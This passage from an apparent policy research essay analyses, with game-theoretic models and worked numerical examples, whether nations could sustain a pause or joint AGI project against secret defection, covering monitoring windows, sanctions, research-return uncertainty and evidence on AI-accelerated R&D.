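The left side is the downside of defecting, which consists of the better interim returns the defector gives up and the danger that restraint would have avoided. The right side is the gain, which is a head start if AGI arrives immediately or one round of extra returns if it doesn't.

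For example, let g = 1, b = 0.5, f = 1.5, c = 1, A − B = 10 and x = 0.3.

| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (n) | Average rounds until AGI | Chance that a defector gets AGI before its rival responds | Cost of defecting | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7% | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 35% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 56% | 1.125 | 1.8 |

Cooperation holds comfortably at n = 0.9, breaks even at 0.5 and fails at 0.2. In a single round, both countries would accelerate, because the head start adds 2 to a country's payoff and the danger subtracts only 1. Restraint would also fail at every value of n if each country had to choose one pace permanently and could not react to the other. Cooperation at n = 0.9 therefore depends entirely on the threat that if one country accelerates, the other will race in response.

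### Short and long timelines

If AGI is probably many rounds away, a defector is unlikely to reach it before its rival responds, and it gives up many rounds of better returns from cooperating. If AGI is close, the defector may win before any punishment begins, and it has less future cooperation to lose. With n at 0.9, the countries in the example would not defect even if coming first were worth 230 more than coming second, but with n at 0.2, they would refrain only if the difference were below about 5.8.

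Extra sanctions do little to deter defection when timelines are short. At n = 0.2, the gain from defecting exceeds the cost by 0.675. Suppose the other country also threatens a one-off sanction if AGI has not arrived by the end of the round. It would be able to impose the sanction only one time in five, so the sanction must be at least 3.4 to offset the gain, or 6.8 if the defector sees only a 50% chance that the threat will be carried out. At that point the defector can expect just 0.125 in further interim returns, so nearly all of the sanction would have to come out of its benefits from AGI itself.

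Faster detection is more promising. A round in this model is effectively the time one country takes to notice what the other has done and change course. If that takes a year and AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within the year, n is 0.2. If it takes three months and the yearly chance is the same, n is about 0.67. Interim payoffs per round are then a quarter as large, but a defector loses more (1.25) than it gains (0.83), so cooperation holds. Cutting the response time to six months would not be enough.

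The model holds n fixed, although Abraham and colleagues note that accumulating research could make AGI more likely in each successive round. That could undermine cooperation well before AGI is close. If both countries knew when restraint was bound to collapse, neither would fear later punishment for defecting in the last round before that date. Cooperation would then unravel backwards from that date, as it does in a game with a known final round. Uncertainty about the date helps sustain cooperation, as it does in ordinary repeated games. Measuring AI progress could reduce that uncertainty, which would make planning easier but could also make the unravelling happen sooner.

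### When repetition makes rivalry worse

In a later RAND paper, Root is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root starts from a single-round game that ends in mutual sabotage, then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry between the United States and China less stable. Root finds conditions under which the two could cooperate on nonproliferation only when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control, and the spread of dangerous systems.

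A longer future can make it more valuable to weaken a rival, as well as to cooperate with one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas, who showed in 2000 that two sides may fight even when neither misjudges the other, because an advantage won now also brings benefits later. The model by Abraham and colleagues leaves out this effect because a country in it can outpace its rival but cannot damage it, so a longer future only favours restraint. That assumption is optimistic for a joint project whose members could sabotage each other's data centres.

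### A race without a finish line

In a staged model, the best choice depends on how far each side has got in the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily in the background, more slowly than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

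Unlike in the RAND model, no firm can win outright. A firm that gets ahead earns more and its rival earns less, but the rival can always continue. Only a disaster ends the game. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, the firms keep pace with safety research out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects of the other.

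Suppose that racing together would make both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Pacing together is then worth more than racing together once racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to 5% a year. The risk may have to be even higher to deter one firm from racing while its rival holds back. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

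Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new capabilities hidden until they deploy them. The longer a firm hides a capability, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by breaking away. This lead brings extra profit in their model, but in a bid for decisive advantage it could prevent the rival from ever responding.

### Gan's agreement game

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines how long rivals have to respond and what they would have to give up to use that time well. In the main example, two countries agree to stop frontier development for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. Either country can secretly resume development. If the other finds out within the response window, it restarts its own programme and the two race. If it doesn't find out in time, the secret programme becomes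 what Gan calls a breakout, which corresponds to a successful bid.

Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4, with control split equally if both pause or both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. These assumptions give four payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
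|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time, compared with 2.5 for complying. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if it doesn't, and its expected payoff equals that of complying when the chance of being caught is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. A monitoring system that misses two thirds of breakouts can still deter them, provided that the rival would really restart after a finding of cheating, which Gan tests separately.

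The remaining 68% is the same as the break-even odds in the one-decision model. There, p* = (C − L + qS) / (V − L + qS), where L − qS is what a failed defector has left after punishment. Here, staying (C) is worth 2.5, success (V) is worth 3.2 and a defector that fails has 1.0 left, so:

p* = (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 1.5/2.2 ≈ 68%

The cost of monitoring does not affect the result, because both countries pay it before they decide whether to cheat.

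Deterrence at this level leaves no margin for error. A government that slightly overestimated its ability to hide a programme would cheat, and would then have about a two in three chance of getting away with it. The partners might want more protection, but they would have to give something up to get it.

In Gan's model, monitors find evidence of cheating at random times, on average m times a month. The chance of catching a cheat within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher from the pause than from a race, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. For a 32% chance of detection, the window must therefore last at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.9 months.

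At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, so the leader has 12 months to respond. Deterrence then requires 0.032 findings a month, well within the monitoring the countries would accept. But even if they spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout by the follower would succeed 51% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take about three and a half times the monitoring they would accept.

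### The shrinking response window

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and in Gan's example their computing power doubles every six months. The visible gap between their AI systems stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and closes the gap faster.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the pause after monitoring costs | Does cooperation hold? |
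|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth, so both countries would rather race. Mutual racing is also a stable outcome before that date, so month 18.9 is only the latest point at which cooperation is possible.

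A fixed standard for inspectors would therefore become inadequate as the pause went on. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret programme would be fast enough at the start, but a follower that began cheating in month 12 would overtake the leader 8.6 months later. Gan suggests that a longer agreement could tighten its detection standard over time or schedule an earlier restart.

The date when cooperation ends varies considerably with the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, close to the end of the pause, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. Cooperation ends earlier, at month 10.9, if either the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a finding or computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If both countries commit to equal safety research, the pause becomes safer and so more valuable, and cooperation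 lasts until month 25.5.

Gan includes no punishment beyond a return to racing, but adding one is easy. If the partners also impose a sanction of 0.5 on a country they catch defecting, that country is left with 0.5 instead of 1.0. The break-even odds then rise from 68% to 74%, the shortest workable window falls to 5.4 months, and cooperation holds until about month 25.7. A sanction of 1.0 would extend cooperation to about month 30.6. Tariffs and exclusion could thus make up for weaker monitoring or a shorter window, but only if someone catches the defector in time.

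### Rivals that are nearly equal

The example above relies on a follower far weaker than the leader. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source shrinks as the follower catches up, which is why closing a six-month gap takes it 12 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement could not start at Gan's baseline cost, though it could at half that cost.

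If the two countries have equally capable AI, one that cheats takes the lead at once, so the other has no time to respond before falling behind. An agreement can then work only if a small lead is harmless. Gan measures the size of a decisive lead in months of full-speed development, counted from the start of the pause. In the example, cooperation is never possible if six months of such progress would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

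*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar danger in a one-decision model of a moratorium on superintelligence. The temptation to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level, because cutting a few corners can decide who wins. Moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes pausing rational in more cases, since neither state can count on winning a race.

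These results complicate the argument that close rivals have the most to gain from a truce. They may dislike the odds of an open race, but each also has less time to react if the other cheats. Aarne and Petrie suggest that where even a brief breach could bring decisive advantage, chips that block forbidden uses might make an agreement more stable than chips that only reveal them. Blocking does not depend on a quick response, although a party might still find a workaround.

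Unequal stakes also give the follower more reason to cheat. If the leader expected to win 55% of control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from the pause, and cooperation would end in month 10.8. At 60%, it would end in month 2.9.

### What counts as decisive

Gan's main example treats the follower as successful once it overtakes the paused leader. This may overstate the follower's success. If the follower cheated from the start and the leader stayed paused for the full 36 months, the follower would move ahead for a time. But it would then have no leader to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. After restarting on schedule, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, in month 39.6.

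Gan acknowledges that if decisive advantage meant reaching that milestone first, the follower's breakout in this example would not be decisive. The payoff of 3.2 makes sense only if even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a state could use it before either side reached the milestone. A government that doubted this would have much less reason to cheat, and the response window would matter less.

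The dates are illustrations and tell us little about how long a real agreement would last. Gan writes that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the costs, risks and monitoring technology are also assumptions. The model covers only one review of the agreement at a time. Gan expects that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, while false alarms and private monitoring could make it harder.

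The value of success has an especially large effect. In Gan's example, a breakout is worth only 1.28 times as much as cooperation. If it were worth three times as much as cooperation (a value of 7.5), with nothing else changed, the break-even odds of success would fall from 68% to 23%. Monitors would then have to catch 77% of breakouts, which would require a response window of about 26 months at the price the countries are willing to pay. The leader has at most 12 months, so the agreement would fail on its first day.

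## Uncertain returns to AI research and the defector's expected payoff

A government that considers leaving a joint project has to guess how far ahead a programme of its own would get. Its lead would depend on the returns to AI research, meaning how much extra capability a given increase in research effort or computing power yields. A small head start can grow into a long lead if each advance makes the next one easier, but even a large programme may gain little if each advance is harder to find than the last. Two governments with the same average forecast can face very different gambles if one of them is much less sure of it.

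### How uncertainty changes the odds

Suppose a lead of 12 months is decisive (one of the values Gan tries) and anything shorter leaves the defector open to punishment. A member expects defecting to put it 6 months ahead of its partners. If its forecast follows a bell curve, there is about a two-thirds chance that the lead falls within one standard deviation of 6 months. With a standard deviation of 3 months, the member has a 2% chance of reaching 12 months. With a standard deviation of 12 months, it has a 31% chance, although the expected lead is 6 months in both cases.

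For a member that expects an 18-month lead, uncertainty has the opposite effect. The table also gives the sanction needed to deter each member, assuming that the threat is certain to be carried out and that staying is worth 1, success 3 and an unpunished shortfall 0.8.

| Standard deviation | Success odds, expected lead 6 months | Sanction needed | Success odds, expected lead 18 months | Sanction needed |
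|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | None | 98% | 86 |
| 6 months | 16% | 0.18 | 84% | 10.4 |
| 12 months | 31% | 0.69 | 69% | 4.3 |

The spread of possible research returns matters because a bid for decisive advantage either succeeds or fails. A member that expects to fall short loses little if research goes worse than expected, since it would have failed anyway, but better results could give it a large enough lead to succeed. A member that expects to succeed gains little from better results and could lose a lot from worse ones. If the payoff rose steadily with each month of lead, good and bad surprises would cancel out and only the average lead would matter.

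Uncertainty therefore makes defection more attractive to a member who is likely to fail and less attractive to one who is likely to succeed. In the table, the second effect is too weak to prevent defection, because a failed defector has only 0.8 to lose. It could be strong enough if the prize were smaller. In Gan's main example, the break-even odds are 68%, or 74% with an extra sanction of 0.5. A member with odds of 69% would stay in the project only if that sanction applied, while one with odds of 84% would defect either way. Better forecasts of AI progress would thus deter some members from defecting and encourage others to defect.

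The chance of success also depends on the shape of the forecast. A government might see a 10% chance of runaway progress that gives it a 33-month lead, and otherwise expect a lead of 3 months. Its average expected lead is again 6 months, with a standard deviation of 9 months. Its chance of success is 10%, whereas a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation would give 25%.

A defector can also choose how much risk to take. A cautious research plan with an expected lead of 8 months and a standard deviation of 3 has a 9% chance of passing the threshold. A defector with such poor odds would do better with a riskier plan that has an expected lead of only 6 months but a standard deviation of 12. Similarly, in Cabral and Anderson's general model of competition in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they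 are far enough behind. Participants who were ahead in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also chose the unsafe option less often. Risk-taking also depends on hostility. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard whose rival is only moderately adversarial does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

### When uncertainty favours a pause

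Roussel and colleagues find that moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational in more cases, which seems to contradict the first half of the threshold example. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means taking every precaution, and one of the two still wins. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

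1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With σ near zero, the smallest lead decides the race. With a large σ, the race is close to a coin toss. Racing against a rival that pauses adds 0.15 to a state's relative capability.

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "strategic worlds":

- Safe Harmony: both states pause.
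- Trust: both prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- Preemption: both race.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Which world the states are in depends on the cost of a catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, the paper's formulas give these boundaries:

| Uncertainty (σ) | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
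|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | Cost below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

Doubling the uncertainty halves the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable. Reducing the winner's advantage by 30% would lower that cost almost as much, from 1.6 to 0.81.

For equal states, this agrees with what the threshold example implies for a favourite. A state that races alone has an 82% chance of winning when σ is 0.1 but only 68% when σ is 0.2, because luck is then more likely to outweigh its head start.

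The two models give different results for the laggard. If it is 0.3 behind, its chance of winning by racing alone rises from 18% to 32% as the uncertainty doubles, as one would expect from the threshold example. But its chance of winning if both pause also rises, from 5% to 18%, so racing adds about 14 percentage points at either level of uncertainty. Since only a state that wins by racing can cause a catastrophe, the laggard's greater chance of winning also raises the risk it creates, from 2.7% to 4.8%. The cost of catastrophe at which it prefers to pause therefore falls from 3.9 to 1.9.

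The difference comes from what a state gets if it holds back. In the threshold example, staying has a fixed value, but in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that pauses keeps its chance of winning, and uncertainty makes that chance more valuable. A joint project with agreed shares is closer to the threshold example, so uncertainty would probably tempt its weaker members to defect. If the members expected the project to break up before anyone reached superintelligence, a weak member might prefer to wait.

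### Why the reason for failure matters

Uncertain returns to AI research also affect how much a sanction hurts the defector. If a bid fails because the defector ran its programme badly while AI elsewhere advanced quickly, exclusion is a severe punishment, because the partners' models are valuable and the defector has nothing as good. But the defector loses little from exclusion if the bid fails because AI research yields little for anyone.

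Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.4 probability that returns to AI research are steep. Its bid for decisive advantage would succeed with probability 0.6 if returns are steep and zero if they are flat. It would lose 1.2 from exclusion if returns are steep and 0.2 if they are flat.

| Returns | Probability | Chance of shortfall | Cost of exclusion | Contribution to expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
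| Steep | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| Flat | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

The expected sanction is 0.31. Multiplying the average loss from exclusion (0.6) by the overall chance of a shortfall (76%) gives 0.46, which overstates the deterrent by almost half because 79% of the shortfalls happen in the world where exclusion does the defector little harm.

The error can change whether the threat of exclusion deters defection. Suppose staying in the project is worth 1, a successful bid is worth 3, and a failed bid that goes unpunished is worth 0.8 on average, with more to lose when returns to research are steep. An unpunished bid is then worth 1.33, which is 0.33 more than staying. Exclusion appears large enough to offset that gain when calculated from the averages, but it falls just short.

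A trade embargo that lowered the defector's payoff by 0.6 in both worlds would deliver the full 0.46 and deter the member. The harm from losing export markets or access to foreign banks doesn't depend on how productive AI research turns out to be, unless AI has made the defector's economy self-sufficient. Chip cutoffs and a return to racing share the weakness of exclusion, since neither is much of a threat to a state that has just learned that extra computing power helps little. Partners that rely on AI-related sanctions should therefore add sanctions unrelated to AI.

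*The IAEA Solution*, a paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This problem would affect such a pact less if the shared discoveries kept their value when AI research yielded less than expected.

Early detection lowers the defector's odds of success and raises the expected loss from exclusion. Suppose the partners can stop half of the bids that would otherwise succeed. The overall odds of success fall from 24% to 12%, and more of the failures now happen in the world with steep returns, where exclusion hurts. The expected loss from exclusion rises from 0.31 to 0.46, while the temptation drops to about 0.14, so a threat that had narrowly failed to deter defection is now more than three times as large as it needs to be.

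### Starting, learning and stopping

So far we have assumed that the defector commits to a full bid before learning the returns. In practice it could begin with a small secret programme and give up if the results were poor. Economists call this flexibility a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy or sell.

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, gives a simple example. The first phase of a project costs $1 and has a 50% chance of completing it. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.8. Its expected cost is $3, so a firm that had to finish the project would lose $0.2 on average. A firm that can quit after the first phase gains $0.4 on average, because it pays $1 for a 50% chance of $2.8.

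The same reasoning makes defection more attractive. Suppose that, whatever the returns to research, staying is worth 1 and a bid that falls short but goes unpunished is worth 0.8. Suppose also that the partners would respond to any defection they discover with an embargo that lowers the member's payoff by 0.6. With the same odds as before, a full bid is worth 0.87, so the member stays. Now suppose it can first run a small secret trial that reveals whether returns are steep. If they are flat, it stops and remains a member in good standing. If they are steep, it goes ahead with a bid worth 1.88. The whole plan is worth 1.35, well above the value of staying.

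A trial changes the member's overall success odds of 24% to 60% after good news and zero after bad news. No later punishment could deter this member after good news, because 60% is far above one third, the highest odds at which punishment can work. The partners therefore have to deter the trial itself. If a member caught at that stage suffers the same embargo, the partners need to catch about 31% of trials before the trials produce a result. A small training run is likely to be harder to detect than a full bid.

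Pindyck distinguishes uncertainty that only investment can resolve, which favours starting early, from uncertainty that resolves with time, which favours waiting. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal probability. Investing now gains $0.20. Waiting a year and investing only if the cost falls gains $0.60 on average.

If a joint project measures the returns to AI research and shares the results, members no longer need secret trials to find out whether a bid for decisive advantage would be worthwhile. But they may be waiting for results that favor a bid, so a few years without defection would not prove that the sanctions work.

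Rivalry can destroy the value of waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that in ordinary patent races, enough uncertainty can lead both firms to hold off. In its model, two states race to deploy AGI, and a catastrophe harms the loser as much as the winner, so it doesn't affect whether a state prefers to go first or second. Suppose deployment costs 1 and has a 50% chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing. A state then prefers to go first if the prize is worth more than 2. But if a catastrophe causes a loss of 10, deployment has a negative expected payoff unless the prize is worth at least 12. When the prize is worth between 2 and 12, states race even though they expect to lose by doing so. The paper calls this range the "suicide region".

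Uncertainty may still affect a race despite this result. The paper describes the prize as fluctuating at random, but it calculates its thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, so volatility never enters them. It leaves for future research how much the option to wait is worth. The result also requires a rival that will deploy if the other state doesn't, so the option to wait keeps its value while a joint project holds together.

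### What members know about one another

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, separate uncertainty about AI research from uncertainty about a rival, which is easy to confuse with it. In their model, two states each have a randomly drawn level of research capability. Each then decides how much to spend on safety, which slows its progress. The winner deploys the technology, and the more it spent on safety, the less likely the technology is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

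A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues use its inverse, σ, so their values of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to a decisiveness of 10 and 5. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both know each other's as well. The first case is always at least as safe as the second, because a state that doesn't know its own capability sees little point in taking risks. When both capabilities are known, states that are far apart compete less, but states that are close cut corners to get ahead. In the example they plot, knowing both capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own if decisiveness is below about 6, and more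 dangerous if it is higher.

Close rivals can accept very high risks. If even the smallest lead decides the race and the loser keeps only a tenth of the value of winning, a leader known to be 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% risk of disaster, and one known to be 0.09 ahead accepts a 90% risk.

Members of a joint project would be in a similar position. They would use the same AI models and inspect one another's data centres, so they would be close in capability and know it. If a small lead were decisive, this openness could encourage defection. However, the model includes no agreement or inspectors, and inspections also make cheating easier to catch. The partners might get that benefit with less of the danger if inspections verified that everyone had kept to the agreed limits but did not reveal how well each member's researchers were doing.

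Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain much of the change.

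A bluff can backfire. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Likewise, a member of a joint project that exaggerated its abilities to discourage a partner from competing might frighten that partner into a bid for decisive advantage.

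Monitoring may also have different effects early and late in a race. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, an earlier draft of the real-options paper, argues that reliable monitoring calms a race early on, because a state that can see its rival is years from AGI has no need to hurry. Near the end of the race, the same monitoring could show a laggard that it is about to lose and prompt it to deploy an unsafe system first.

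In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find another way transparency can backfire. Two firms develop a technology that will cause a disaster at some unknown level of capability, and each can stop for good at any time. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop before the danger gets too high. If each learns this slowly, racing until disaster strikes can be a stable outcome. But when each firm has only moderate trust that the other is rational, somewhat faster detection means that a firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, and an agreement to stop immediately can collapse. Still faster detection restores the agreement. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none when members of a joint project are deciding who should halt first.

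### Risk aversion and agreements made in advance

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the United States and China could both gain from agreeing in advance that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

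Risk aversion can greatly raise the chance of success a government would need before defecting. Suppose that a loyal member receives 20% of the resources that superintelligence makes available, a successful defector gets everything, and a failed one is left with 1%. A government that valued resources in proportion to their amount would defect if its chance of success were above 19%. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume a relative risk aversion of 1.4, which means that each doubling of wealth cuts the value of an extra dollar by about 62%. A government with that level of risk aversion would defect only if its chance of success were above 83%.

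In the threshold example, this would restrain the favourite with an expected lead of 18 months if the lead's standard deviation were 12 months, because its chance of success would be 69%. If the standard deviation were 6 months, its chance would be 84%, and it would just be willing to defect.

The figure of 1.4 describes how people feel about their own wealth, and a ruler who wants to dominate others may not feel the same way about power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to create so much wealth that a smaller share could be worth more to a state than the expected gain from fighting for all of it. This argument is persuasive for a government that cares about living standards, but less so for one that measures itself against its rivals.

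Risk aversion also makes a distrustful member harder to keep. If the same government sees a 20% chance that a partner will secretly win and leave it with 1%, staying is risky too, and the minimum chance of success at which it would defect falls from 83% to 66%.

A sharing agreement has to be signed while each side still believes it could lose. Uncertain returns to research make this easier, because a state with a 69% chance of winning has a reason to insure itself, while one with a 98% chance has very little. As research reveals who is ahead, the favourite will ask for a larger share or refuse to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the winner no longer has any incentive to share once it has superintelligence.

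A promise to share is hard to believe even if both sides sign it early, because a member that planned to break it would have every reason to make it anyway. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that knows whether it would exploit a decisive advantage against its rival. The rival does not know this and has to judge from the state's earlier behaviour whether to trust it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models how a believable guarantee to the loser affects a state's incentive to go first. In the model, guaranteeing the loser a quarter of the prize doubles the value the prize must have before a state prefers to go first, and guaranteeing an equal split removes the incentive. To make the guarantee believable, the partners would have to hand over part of the benefits before anyone had won. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential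 parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, to prevent any one group from gaining too much power. A joint project could do the same among its members, so that a loyal member's share depended partly on equipment in its own territory. This would give those members more computing power both to respond to a defection and to attempt one.

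## Evidence on the odds that a bid would succeed

The models so far take the odds of success as given. To estimate them, a government would have to judge whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up their own improvement, how far this would put the government ahead of its partners, and whether that lead would be decisive. There are now good measurements of how well AI does research, but far fewer of how leads grow and how long they last. Whether any lead would be decisive is still disputed.

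### Measurements of automated research

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the system completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

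The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. A pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

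Results from inside AI companies are less impressive than the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

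By METR's standard of succeeding half the time, the horizon on OpenAI's own work was therefore still no more than a few hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same comparison at a success rate of 80% and finds that horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than test tasks and often have no answer that a computer can check. Still, progress in OpenAI's data was rapid, with success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripling in seven months.

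A defector would also need AI that chooses good experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. Each model designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The study then compared how much compute each model needed to match the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

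The efficiency with which models use computing to reach good results has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling only every 14 months before that. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' final scores have kept improving at their old rate. Experiments that need less computing would help a defector with few chips, but they would not necessarily lead it to discoveries that its partners could not make.

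Researchers also chose the problems in *TasteVal*, and AI does worse when it has to judge what is worth working on. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton 2026), models compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another human researcher. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

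### The speed-up at Anthropic

A bid's chances depend on how much all this speeds up AI progress as a whole. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and access to staff that the company provided. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

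Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can't check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

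An estimate from public data supports the same conclusion but is easier to dispute. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) put that figure into several standard economic models, and each implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

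### Whether computing power limits the feedback

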